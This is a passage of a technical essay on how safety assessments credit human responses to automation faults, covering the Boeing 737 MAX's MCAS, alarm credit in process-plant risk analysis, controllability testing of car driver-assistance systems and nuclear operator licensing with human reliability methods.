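To test how pilots would respond, Boeing made the simulator's stabiliser move as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column get heavier. Boeing did not simulate a faulty sensor because, it told the NTSB, it wanted to examine how pilots responded to the movement regardless of its cause.

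In service, a faulty sensor triggered several alerts as well as the stabiliser movement. On all three flights, the stall warning shook the captain's column and the crew received alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, each indicating a different problem. The Lion Air crew that landed safely worked through three checklists, only one of which dealt with the stabiliser. The NTSB cited research showing that competing alerts can narrow pilots' attention and make their responses late or badly prioritised. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered this effect.

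The simulator test therefore made the fault much easier to understand than it was in flight, because a moving stabiliser is the obvious thing to deal with when nothing else is going wrong. The experiments on surprise varied when pilots expected a fault, but Boeing's test also removed the other faults that pilots might have suspected. A good result shows that a pilot can handle a runaway stabiliser when it is the only fault, but it is weak evidence that a pilot will identify one among several alarms.

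Boeing's engineers had foreseen some of these alarms. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found that MCAS was undoing his trim, another wrote that the pilot could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but didn't otherwise consider it a safety issue. Participants in a meeting that month discussed a false high reading. According to the minutes in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure report, they noted that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react, and that MCAS was "small in comparison". They decided no redesign was necessary. They treated the extra alarms as a reason to worry less about MCAS, when the alarms could have prompted a harder simulator test.

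Boeing also judged repeated activations to be no worse than one. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that after two uncorrected activations, the column became too heavy to move.

### A type rating that left out MCAS

Pilots who moved to the MAX held valid licences and qualifications for the 737, but most had never heard of MCAS. Boeing had described it in a 2014 training presentation for Southwest Airlines. The company later had references to MCAS removed from documents for airlines, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that the removal coincided with the 2016 redesign that made the system more powerful. Boeing also tried to persuade regulators not to require the more expensive simulator training for the MAX, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*.

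The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA board that assesses training needs was not fully aware of MCAS, because the draft operating manual no longer described it, and so could not properly judge what pilots should learn about it. An airline could therefore have complete and accurate records that its crews had finished the approved training, even though nobody had properly considered whether that training covered MCAS.

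Pilots cannot learn every way a stabiliser might run away, and one procedure that works for all of them is easier to remember, so there is a reasonable argument for leaving such details out. But the argument holds only if the fault looks like the one pilots have practised. In that fault, the motor suddenly drives the stabiliser towards one end of its travel, and in its rating Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise continuous movement. MCAS stopped after about ten seconds and started again only after the pilots had corrected the trim, so a crew could easily think that each correction had worked.

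Knowing about the fault might not have been enough either. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual. The new text described the symptoms of a faulty sensor and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew flew four months later and apparently used the switches while the aircraft was still badly out of trim. The Joint Authorities Technical Review explains that once the motor is off, pilots have to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, which takes more force the faster the aircraft flies and the further it is out of trim. Pilots therefore need to trim the nose back up electrically before they cut the motor off. Practice in a simulator could have taught this better than a paragraph in a manual.

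### Better pilots or a better design

Some people in aviation argued that good airmanship would have saved both aircraft. In Boeing's account of the 2016 discussions, its experts thought crews would handle a faulty sensor using "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures". The earlier Lion Air flight supports this view, because an ordinary crew who knew nothing of MCAS worked out what to do. The pilots of Flight 610 also had enough time to stop MCAS. Their trim switches worked each time, and if they had trimmed the nose up and then used the cutout switches, they could probably have flown on.

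The three flights went wrong at different steps, or not at all:

| Flight | Noticed the trim | Recognised the fault | Cut off the motor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight | Yes, and countered it | After several activations | Yes, after one attempt to turn it back on | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | Yes, and countered it more than 20 times | No sign in the flight data | No sign in the flight data | Crashed |
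| Ethiopian 302 | Yes, and countered it twice | Apparently | Apparently, but while out of trim and not for the whole flight | Crashed |

The pilots of flight 610 were attentive and active, but they seem not to have understood the situation. Training can improve that understanding, so the airmanship argument is partly right. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA review training to make sure crews can handle an aircraft that is badly out of trim.

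But a manufacturer sells aircraft to airlines worldwide and has to design for the pilots who will fly them. Clint Balog, who teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, told reporters that some pilots stay focused under almost unlimited warnings. He also said better testing could help account for differences in skill and experience, the Daily Herald reported. Boeing could justify its rating only if nearly every licensed crew would cope, not just a good one.

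The in-service record is tiny, but it is hard to reconcile with that. If 99% of crews would have handled the fault, the chance that at least two of the first three crews to face it would crash is about 3 in 10,000. At 90%, the chance is still only about 3 in 100. This calculation treats the crews as independent and assumes that no other crews handled the same fault without it being recorded. Three cases can't establish the true success rate, but under these assumptions a rate close to 100% is very unlikely.

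AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* reports that when the NTSB published its findings, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that the agency was not trying to apportion blame among the pilots. He described a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX and what crews had faced. Closing that gap could take better training, clearer alerts or a design that does less harm when pilots respond badly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review preferred to remove hazards through design and to rely as little as possible on pilots as the main protection.

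### The redesign and new rules

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA (2021) review of its return to service listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and no longer activates repeatedly in response to one high reading. In January 2020 Boeing reversed its position and backed simulator training for pilots before they flew the MAX again, and the FAA required that training when it lifted the grounding in November. The training prepared pilots better, but the redesign probably did more for safety because a single bad sensor can no longer create the same emergency.

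Changing how manufacturers predict pilots' responses has taken longer. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and it asked the FAA to develop and then require methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that there was no way to evaluate the probability of human error with a particular design.

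Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It ordered an expert review of the pilot response times that manufacturers assume, including for failures that set off several conflicting alerts. The reviewers had to consider varying levels of pilot competency and differences in training around the world. The FAA's *N 8110.120* lists the kinds of information that count as safety-critical, including any handling problem that flight-control software must correct for the aircraft to meet the rules. This description fits MCAS well.

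Two and a half years after the law, manufacturers still had no guidance on how to validate these assumptions, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA). The FAA had published draft guidance on safety assessments in December 2022. GAMA's working group recommended that the industry develop its own method and test assumptions on a representative group of pilots, in tests that combine the failed system with the rest of the flight deck. Such tests would have exposed the main weakness in Boeing's test. In December 2024 GAMA published a method for predicting crew errors, judging their severity and validating the predictions.

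The FAA certified the smallest and largest versions of the MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, under closer scrutiny. It approved the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after reviewing human factors and crew alerts and requiring changes to the flight-control software (FAA, 2026). It approved the MAX 10 on 20 October. According to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026), no earlier commercial aircraft had been through certification with all of the 2020 law's requirements in force.

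The MAX 10 has a new system for dealing with false angle-of-attack readings and lets pilots silence false stall and overspeed warnings. In Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), a Boeing pilot explains that the existing system requires a crew with a sensor problem to work through an extensive checklist, and that the new system greatly simplifies this. Boeing has an interest in presenting the upgrade favourably, but the change does address the multiple alerts that the NTSB criticised. Under the law described in the Federal Register (2025), every newly built MAX will need these features or their equivalents to receive an airworthiness certificate from October 2027. Aircraft already in service must have them by October 2029, more than ten years after the second crash.

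## How plant alarms and car safety standards put a number on human response

Boeing assumed that pilots would counter the MAX's trim fault and did not estimate how many crews would fail to. Chemical engineers and car makers do put a number on human response. Chemical engineers usually count an operator's response to an alarm as reducing a risk by a factor of ten at most. Car makers estimate controllability, the share of drivers expected to avoid harm when a given fault occurs. In both industries, the person's qualifications have little influence on the number.

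### Layers of protection

Process engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide whether a hazard has enough safeguards. The analyst estimates how often a dangerous event would begin, then multiplies that frequency by the chance that each independent safeguard fails when needed:

accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × failure probability of safeguard 1 × failure probability of safeguard 2 × …

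Suppose a control fault would overfill a tank once in ten years. An alarm prompts an operator to close the inlet, but this fails one time in ten, so the tank overflows once in a hundred years. Adding an independent automatic shut-off valve that also fails one time in ten reduces this to once in a thousand years. If the company's limit is once in ten thousand years, it still needs another factor of ten. Training the operators more can't provide it, because the analyst normally may not claim more than a factor of ten for their response, even if they almost never fail.

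The limit is tied to IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries. Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) explains that operator actions belong to the plant's basic control system, for which an analyst can claim a risk reduction factor of less than ten. The laboratory adds that the standard mentions human factors but gives little or no help with including them in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA).

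A plant can claim that an alarm reduces risk more than tenfold, but the requirements are demanding. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from the UK's workplace safety regulator, treats such an alarm as part of a safety instrumented system, so the sensor, alarm, operator and valve must together meet IEC 61511. HSE gives no figure for how reliable an operator is.

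It makes sense to judge the whole chain because operator training cannot prevent equipment failures. Suppose the sensor and alarm fail on 5% of occasions and the operator on 1%. The response then fails about 6% of the time, and a perfect operator would reduce that only to 5%. A claim of a hundredfold risk reduction would therefore need much better equipment as well as much better operators.

### What earns the factor of ten

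*Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* reports that engineers disagree about how much credit an alarm response deserves, and that some are very conservative. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, the process-safety consultants Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) defend using people as a safeguard, pointing out that instruments fail too and that a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown. But they attach conditions to the credit, and training is only one of them.

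The response must be independent of whatever started the event and of the other safeguards. An analyst can't credit an operator with correcting their own mistake, because the fatigue or distraction that caused it may still be there. The alarm must be independent too. Suppose half of the tank's overfills start because the level sensor sticks, and the same sensor drives the alarm. No alarm sounds in those cases, so the tank overflows about once in 18 years instead of the once in a hundred that the multiplication gave.

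The operator must also have enough time to notice, decide and act between the moment the reading passes its set point and the last moment at which action still works. Bridges and colleagues want this to be more than ten minutes if the operator has to go out into the plant, and more than five if the whole response happens in the control room. For the decision alone, they normally allow five minutes in a simple process and ten in a complex one. Vasquez had 5.6 seconds between the car's first detection of Herzberg and the impact. A plant analyst would never give credit for a response that had to be so quick, though the comparison is not quite fair because braking for a pedestrian needs far less diagnosis than a fault in a chemical process.

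The operator also needs a clear action, set out in a troubleshooting guide that covers how to check whether the alarm is real and how to respond. The site has to train everyone who might be on duty, including those who cover for illness and holidays, and then check that the response works. Bridges and colleagues reject the belief, held by some companies, that a procedure and a training programme are enough to claim the factor of ten, just as they would reject that claim for untested equipment.

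They also rule out LOPA credit for any response that requires the operator to diagnose a novel fault. This is sensible, but it leaves out the unforeseen events that Bainbridge saw as part of the reason for keeping an operator. The operator may well be valuable in such an event, but the safety case can't count on it.

### How much training changes the estimate

Bridges and colleagues offer a calculation that shows how training compares with other influences. It adapts a method from nuclear risk studies, with changes based partly on their consultancy's own data. The analyst starts from a lowest possible error rate of 0.0008 and multiplies it by a factor for practice:

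practice factor = (250 / practices per year)^0.6 + 0.4 × (practices per year / 1,000)²

Real alarms count as practice along with drills. An operator who handles the alarm once a year has a factor of about 27, which gives an error rate of 0.022. The analyst then multiplies this rate by factors for other conditions. High stress doubles it, and so does the slight fatigue that the consultants consider normal in the industry. The result is 0.088, just low enough for the factor of ten.

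Monthly practice would lower the same operator's probability of failure to about 0.02 and make the plant safer, but the analyst would still enter 0.1 in the LOPA.

Practice also can't make up for bad conditions. An incomplete procedure multiplies the error rate by eight, which raises it to 0.70 for the operator with annual practice and 0.16 for the one with monthly practice, too high for either to earn any credit. Extreme fatigue multiplies the rate by 20. Poor training or none multiplies it by ten, while a high level of experience and training only halves it. These multipliers are rough, and another consultancy might choose different ones, but they follow much the same pattern as the NRC's worksheet for control rooms, in which a lack of training raises the error rate a lot and a licence doesn't lower it.

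### What a run of successful drills proves

Bridges and colleagues prefer measurement to calculation, and report drills at three chemical companies, in Malaysia, Canada and the United States. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing a critical alarm, usually with little warning, and timed the response. In 98 tests covering 12 responses, every operator responded correctly within the time limit. The average times for the 12 responses ranged from about two to seven minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes.

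The drills provide performance evidence, and each test takes under 15 minutes. But operators learned of the alarm from the card, so the drills tested only whether they could choose an action and complete it. The consultants say plainly that the drills did not test whether anyone would detect the alarm.

It is also easy to read too much into a run without failures. Suppose each operator has the same chance *p* of passing. The chance that *n* operators all pass is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. If *p* were low, a perfect run would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians usually rule out values of *p* that would make the result less than 5% likely. The lowest value that survives satisfies *pⁿ* = 0.05, so

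lower bound on the pass rate = 0.05^(1/n)

The companies tested each response between five and 12 times. Five passes show that the success rate is at least 55%, and 12 passes show that it is at least 78%. The factor of ten requires a success rate of at least 90%, which takes 29 passes in a row to show. So none of the 12 responses was tested enough to justify its credit on its own.

Taken together, the 98 passes show a success rate of at least 97%. Bridges and colleagues suggest doubling the errors seen in drills to allow for the stress of a real event. That would put the failure rate at about 6% at most, well within the limit. Pooling the results is reasonable if the operators and alarms are alike, and people at the three sites thought they were. But if one of the 12 alarms is much harder than the rest, the difference won't show in the pooled figure.

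### When hundreds of alarms sound

Each card in those drills described a single alarm, but operators in a real emergency can receive hundreds within minutes. On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and operators spent hours trying to bring the plant back under control. A valve that their displays showed as open was shut, and liquid built up behind it. In the 11 minutes before an explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every two or three seconds. The explosion and fires injured 26 people.

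Engineers call this an alarm flood. An operator can't read the messages at that rate, let alone work through a troubleshooting guide for each. Any one of those alarms might have met the conditions for credit if it had sounded alone. The credit assumes that the operator notices the alarm and has several minutes to deal with it, and neither assumption holds during a flood. More training on the individual alarms would have helped little, although training in how to assess the whole plant might have helped more.

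Floods also mean that multiplying the factors for two alarms that go to the same operator counts one safeguard twice, because the operator can miss both at once. Suppose that each response fails 10% of the time, which gives each alarm a factor of ten, and that half of those failures happen in floods, when the operator misses both alarms. Both responses then fail together on about 5% of occasions, so the combined factor is about 19, rather than the 100 that multiplication gives.

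Milford Haven is a single accident, and the bad displays and the stuck valve contributed to it along with the alarm flood. It still shows why a cap is prudent, because the conditions that make an operator's response most necessary can also make it least reliable. Drills on single alarms do not reveal this problem. Boeing's simulator test of MCAS had the same weakness.

### Controllability in cars

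Car makers can't choose their drivers or drill them every year, but they can estimate a fault's controllability, meaning how many drivers would cope with it. The estimate affects how much effort goes into preventing the fault. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, trace this use of controllability to guidelines that a British industry consortium wrote in the 1990s, when software was taking over engine controls.

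Today's rules are in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, better known as ISO 26262, which covers electrical and electronic systems in series-production vehicles. For each hazard, engineers rate how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how controllable it is. Together, these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D carrying the strictest requirements for designing and testing the electronics.

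| Class | Drivers or other road users able to avoid harm | One of ISO's examples | Level required for the most severe hazards in common situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | More than 99% | Steering column blocked when pulling away from a standstill | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% | Loss of power while cornering hard | C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | Brake failure | D |

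Another class, C0, covers faults that anyone can deal with by routine driving, such as a sudden increase in the radio's volume. These faults need no safety level.

The classes resemble the plant engineer's factors of ten. If at least 90% of drivers avoid harm, the driver reduces the risk at least tenfold, and if 99% do, a hundredfold. An untested member of the public can therefore get ten times as much credit as a trained plant operator, but for a different kind of task. Pressing the brake when the steering locks at walking pace takes no diagnosis, and drivers press it hundreds of times a week. The credit is also used differently, because a better class relaxes the requirements on the electronics and does not enter a calculation of accident frequency.

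The evidence behind the two kinds of credit is harder to reconcile. ISO lets engineers base a C1 rating on expert judgement, because a test that proved 99% might need too many people to be feasible, so the larger of the two claims may have weaker evidence behind it. Monkhouse and colleagues describe the usual hazard analysis as desk work, with large spreadsheets and "energetic discussions about probable driver controllability". However, ISO requires engineers to choose the stricter class when there is reasonable doubt, write down what they assume the driver will do, and validate those assumptions on the finished system. A team that followed these rules carefully would catch many bad guesses.

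### Why 20 drivers are not quite enough

A common test for C2 uses 20 drivers. If all 20 meet the pass criteria, engineers may use the result to support a C2 rating, a practice ISO accepts. The number comes from RESPONSE, a series of three European research projects that ran from 1998 to 2008 and produced a code of practice for driver assistance, as EUCAR's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022) recounts.

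The formula for the plant drills applies here too:

| Drivers tested, all passing | Pass rate shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | At least 86% |
| 29 | At least 90% |
| 299 | At least 99% |
| 2,995 | At least 99.9% |

ISO gives the figure for 20 drivers as 85%, which is below the 90% at which C2 begins. A fault that only 88% of drivers can control belongs in C3, yet it has about an 8% chance of passing the test. If a company reran the test with new drivers after each failure, the chance of at least one pass in three attempts would be about one in five. Adding nine drivers to the test would raise the figure to 90%.

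The test is, however, hard to pass. A fault that 95% of drivers can control is in the middle of C2, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 drivers will fail to control it. Most faults that pass easily are therefore well above the threshold. ISO also describes the 20 results as only "a basic indication of validity". The test is a reasonable screen for bad designs, but quoting a pass as proof that 90% of drivers can control the fault is misleading.

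A regulator might also want more than 95% confidence. Westerhuis, Stuiver and colleagues (2021), in *Framework for Testing Human Factors and Type Approval*, suggest that a 5% chance of approving an unsafe system may be too lenient for road safety, and mention 1% or 0.1% as alternatives. At 1%, if 20 out of 20 drivers pass, the test shows a pass rate of at least 79%. Showing at least 90% takes 44 drivers, and all of them must pass.

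### Real users and real surprise

The formula's result applies only to people like those tested, under the test conditions. Suppose a fifth of a car's buyers have never used its assistance system, and 70% of them would cope with a certain fault, compared with 98% of the other buyers. Overall, about 92% of buyers would cope. If a company tests 20 experienced users, there is a 67% chance that all of them will cope. With a representative mix of 20 buyers, the chance falls to about 21%. Testing more experienced users would make the estimate more precise, but no more accurate for buyers as a whole.

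Anyone with a driving licence could in principle take part, but Westerhuis and colleagues stress that licence holders differ widely in skill and experience. Drivers learned what the driving test required when they took it, and many have never used the newer systems, even ones fitted in their own cars. Some received little instruction beyond the owner's manual. One option is to test only the less skilled drivers, though Westerhuis and colleagues admit that this group is hard to define.

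Experienced users can be a worse case than newcomers, because people tend to forget a system's limits and pay less attention as they grow confident with it. Many owners reach that stage, since 69% of the drivers surveyed in FIA's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2026) said they used adaptive cruise control frequently or all the time. Neither a sample of first-time users nor a sample of enthusiasts would capture both this inattention and beginners' mistakes.

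Surprise makes large tests even harder, because each driver can be truly surprised only once. Fifteen runs each by 20 drivers would produce 300 results, but they would not show that 99% of drivers cope with an unexpected fault. Showing that would take 299 different drivers who don't know the fault is coming.

Wiggerich's *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments* describes a better test, which Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute ran on a closed track. The 39 participants thought they were judging a new car's comfort. They followed another car at up to 60 km/h for about half an hour. Twenty used Tesla's Autopilot, which steered and kept the distance while they watched, and 19 drove the same car model themselves. Then an experimenter took a dummy vehicle out of a tent and placed it in the lane, and the car in front swerved aside about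 one second before it would have hit the dummy. Autopilot could not avoid the collision unless the driver stepped in.

Three of the 20 Autopilot users hit the dummy, and none of the 19 manual drivers did. The assisted car failed under the 20-driver rule. The difference in collisions could be due to chance, since a gap this large would arise fairly often in groups this small (p = 0.079). The near misses are more convincing, because half of the Autopilot users came within one second of a collision and no manual driver did.

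Autopilot kept the shortest following distance it offered, while the manual drivers chose their own, so some of the difference may come from following distance instead of attention.

The study also shows that the choice of pass mark matters. One criterion required each group's average margin to exceed one second. The Autopilot users passed with an average of 1.26 seconds, even though half of them had margins below one second. An average can look safe because some drivers react very early, even when others react late.

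### Why the licence does not set the class

All 39 participants held a valid licence, so having one could not explain why one group did worse. A licence can't determine a controllability class for much the same reason, because ISO assumes for every class that the driver has a licence, is fit to drive and takes due care. The same licensed driver can be in C1 for a blocked steering column and in C3 for failed brakes, because the class depends on the fault and how much time it leaves the driver to respond.

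The ratings still rely on drivers being licensed. Otherwise, engineers would have to allow for people who had never learned to brake or steer, and few faults would qualify as C1. A licence sets a minimum level of driver competence for the whole scheme, but it does not help an engineer choose between classes.

Automation weakens another part of the assumption. Monkhouse and colleagues argue that the risk model in ISO 26262 assumes a driver who is controlling the car and so knows what is happening around it, which may not be true of someone who only watches. ISO's own examples partly reflect this. The example of a highly automated function with the driver out of the loop is rated C3 because the driver makes no attempt to keep the car on its path, so the driver's licence does not count towards the rating.

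Systems like Autopilot are harder to deal with because the driver is supposed to keep supervising and may not. The collision on the German track happened because the system had reached its limits, not because a part broke. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of this kind. In *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025) explain that the standard treats driver inattention as foreseeable misuse that makes a hazard less controllable. Engineers therefore can't simply assume that the driver will take due care.

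### Monitoring the driver

Regulators have responded by requiring cars to monitor the driver. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. The car must track whether the driver's hands and eyes are on the task, and escalate its warnings if they are not. The driver needs only an ordinary licence.

Driver monitoring suits the problem better than an extra course would. Someone whose licence shows they could once drive attentively may still look at a phone for a few seconds, and a camera can detect this as it happens. Monitoring also acts on noticing, the weakest step, at the moment that step fails.

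Monitoring helps keep the driver in the state the engineers assumed, but a controllability figure also requires finding out how many drivers in that state would avoid the crash. Wiggerich notes that current systems can check hands and eyes but can't tell whether the driver has understood the situation. In earlier track experiments he cites, drivers often had severe trouble avoiding a target even with their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road.

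Drivers can also be mistaken about what the car is doing. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe road studies in which people in a Tesla believed it was steering when it was only controlling the speed, or doing neither. In one study the drivers were alert and keen to stay in control, and a camera would have correctly rated them as attentive, but this confusion remained common.

Consumer safety ratings have tried to reward good supervision. In 2020 Euro NCAP, which tests new cars in Europe, began to balance how much a system assists against how well it keeps the driver engaged. Its experts scored driver engagement by examining features such as the displays and the monitoring system. Wiggerich objects that nobody had checked those scores against how drivers behave, and proposes tests like the one with the dummy to fix this. In 2025 the Dutch government was still considering whether to include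 human factors in vehicle approval, according to van der Ploeg and colleagues.

Performance tests would be difficult to require for every system. Westerhuis and colleagues calculate that detecting small differences in safety can take from 156 to more than 1,500 tests, and they doubt whether that is practical for a single improvement to a car. Manufacturers also change these systems through software updates, and a result from 20 surprised drivers applies only to the version they drove.

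## Licensed operators in nuclear control rooms

Nuclear operators probably have the most demanding qualification of anyone who supervises automation. A US reactor operator's licence covers a particular plant, unlike an ordinary driving licence, which covers almost any car. Operators earn it partly in a simulator of that plant's control room and have to keep passing tests to retain it.

The operators' job also suits qualification unusually well, because courses teach understanding and action better than they teach noticing. When sensors detect a dangerous condition, the reactor shuts down automatically, cooling pumps start and alarms sound, so the crew seldom has to notice an emergency unaided. The operators then have to work out what failed and bring the plant to a stable state with the help of written procedures, and they usually have minutes or hours to do so.

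### Earning and keeping a licence

Applicants start with a 50-question multiple-choice exam on reactor theory, thermodynamics and mechanical components, according to the NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators*. They then take a 75-question exam on their own plant and a two-part operating test. In the walk-through, they perform or talk through tasks around the plant for an examiner. In the simulator, they handle faults as they develop. Senior operators, who direct the rest of the crew, answer 25 more questions and take a more rigorous operating test.

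*Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (Scheetz, Buchanan and colleagues, 2021) sets out how examiners run the licensing tests. In the simulator, applicants work as a crew, typically handling a few failed instruments or pumps and then a major accident. Examiners grade each applicant's diagnosis, use of procedures, handling of the controls and communication. They also decide beforehand which actions are critical to the plant's safety, so a crew can't pass by luck alone.

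Plant owners may write the licensing exams, subject to approval. When the NRC (1998) adopted this arrangement, it continued to conduct and grade the simulator test and the walk-through, which it considered the most performance-based part of licensing. Owners, who need staff, therefore don't decide who passes the part that most resembles the job.

Operators then join a requalification programme that runs in cycles of no more than 24 months. Federal rules, as reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, require them to pass an operating test every year and a comprehensive written exam in each cycle. The same rules, also reproduced in Lexaris' *10 CFR Part 55*, require a physician to examine each operator every two years. To keep a licence active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must spend at least 40 hours on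 shift under another operator's direction before resuming the job.

The rule on recent shifts directly addresses Bainbridge's worry about fading knowledge, and few other licences have a similar requirement. Operators who meet the rule know the plant's current state and quirks. But they get little practice with accidents on an ordinary shift, so they depend on the simulator for that, as pilots do.

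The licensing scheme still leaves much of an operator's work on a quiet night untested. Operators expect a fault in the simulator, as candidates do in other checks. Separate federal rules limit working hours and require drug and alcohol testing, which reduces some causes of inattention but does not measure how well a crew watches its displays at 4 a.m.

### Testing the crew and the control room together

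Licensed operators have also misread their plants. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A control room light showed the electrical command sent to the valve, not the valve's position, and the operators thought it had closed. They also concluded from other misleading readings that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Their training was much weaker than today's, but the displays also contributed to their errors.

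A licensing exam would not reliably expose such a display, because the examiner grades the applicant and not the control room. The NRC therefore also reviews how a new control room was designed, using its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711). In integrated system validation, near the end of the design process, trained crews handle demanding events in the finished control room or a full simulator of it. The developer has to show that people, equipment and procedures together meet set criteria.

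NUREG-0711 contains detailed rules for this test, most of which guard against a flattering result.

| Rule for the test | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Use crews like those who will run the plant, and exclude the designers and anyone who took part in earlier trials | The participants already know how the system works |
| Do not pick especially good or experienced crews | The best crews pass where ordinary ones would fail |
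| Train the crews until their performance is stable, but not on the test events | Crews are still learning the system, or have rehearsed the answers |
| Match the real control room's layout, data and timing | The test leaves out alarms or delays that crews would face in service |
| Include failed instruments, multiple faults and the human actions that matter most to risk | Crews face only textbook accidents that fit the procedures |
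| Set the criteria beforehand | The developer decides afterwards what counts as success |

Boeing's simulator test of MCAS would have broken at least two of these rules, since it left out the false alerts and presented the stabiliser fault alone. The developer of a control room must also measure the crew's workload and awareness of the plant's state, because a crew can reach a good outcome with no margin for error. If the crews miss a pass-or-fail criterion, the developer must resolve the problem before the NRC will accept the design.

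This is better evidence that a crew will intervene correctly than a licence is, because it comes from the equipment the crew will use. But a developer can usually recruit only a few crews, and a typical plant employs about five or six. By the formula for plant drills, if six crews all pass, that shows only that the success rate is at least 61%. Running more events with the same crews would produce more data about those crews but little about how much other crews differ.

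O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997) developed the method for the NRC in *Integrated System Validation*, basing it on argument as well as statistics. The developer argues that the simulator represents the plant, that the measures capture what matters, that the test was free of bias, and that the data support the conclusion. A reviewer can challenge each argument separately. Bloomfield and colleagues would call most such challenges undercutting defeaters.

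Completion times also provide more evidence than pass counts. Six crews who finish within eight minutes when they have 20 give better grounds for confidence than six who finish in 19, though all of them pass. But a wide margin in the events chosen for the test is weak evidence of how crews would handle other events. The test also takes place before the plant runs, so NUREG-0711 calls for the owner to keep monitoring human performance afterwards.

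### How risk studies count training

Risk analysts need an error probability for the crew, but validation with six crews cannot establish one as small as 1%. They therefore use human reliability analysis, which estimates error probabilities from the features of a task. The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA is a recent example. An older and simpler method, Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis (SPAR-H), shows most clearly how much training affects the estimate.

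The SPAR-H analyst starts from a base error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis, or working out what is wrong, and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst then rates eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the displays and controls, fitness for duty, and the organisation's way of working. Each rating has a multiplier:

error probability = base probability × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × … × multiplier 8

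The method's 2005 manual gives these multipliers for diagnosis, among others. Each row changes one condition and leaves the rest normal.

| Condition | Multiplier | Chance of a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Everything normal | 1 | 0.01 |
| High experience and training | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Low experience and training | 10 | 0.1 |
| Extra time, over 30 minutes | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Missing or misleading displays | 50 | 0.5 |
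| Inadequate time | None, failure is certain | 1 |

The manual reserves the "high" rating for operators with extensive experience who have shown mastery. "Normal" already means more than six months of suitable training or experience, so a licence by itself does not lower the estimated error probability. The multipliers for low and high training match those that Bridges and colleagues use for plant alarms. If there isn't enough time, the analyst enters a failure probability of 1, regardless of who is on duty.

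A harder accident shows how training compares with the control room's design. Suppose the crew is under high stress, which doubles the error rate, the fault is highly complex, which multiplies it by five, and the displays are misleading, which multiplies it by 50. Together these give a multiplier of 500 and a "probability" of 5, which is impossible. When three or more conditions are adverse, the analyst therefore uses a correction, in which *M* is the combined multiplier:

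error probability = 0.01 × *M* / (0.01 × (*M* − 1) + 1)

With *M* = 500, the crew misdiagnoses the fault 83% of the time. High training halves *M* to 250 and lowers the error rate to 72%. This prevents about 12 failures in 100, far more than training prevents in an ordinary event, but the crew still usually fails. Replacing the misleading displays with normal ones would reduce *M* to 10 and the error rate to 10%, without extra training.

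These results depend on the accuracy of the multipliers. Boring and Blackman of Idaho National Laboratory noted that the manual did not clearly explain where the multipliers came from. They traced some to older tables of human error rates, and others to expert judgement where no suitable data existed. An analyst can reasonably conclude that bad displays matter much more than extra training, but the difference between 83% and 72% is less precise than it looks. Newer methods raise similar questions. The NRC paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for how IDHEAS-ECA accounts for the effects of such conditions on error rates.

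### Fourteen crews and a broken tube

An international group tested how well human reliability analysis (HRA) methods predict the performance of real crews by comparing their predictions with simulator results at the Halden Reactor Project, a research centre in Norway. *International HRA Empirical Study* (Bye, Lois and colleagues) reports the main experiment, in which 14 licensed European nuclear power crews faced two versions of the same accident.

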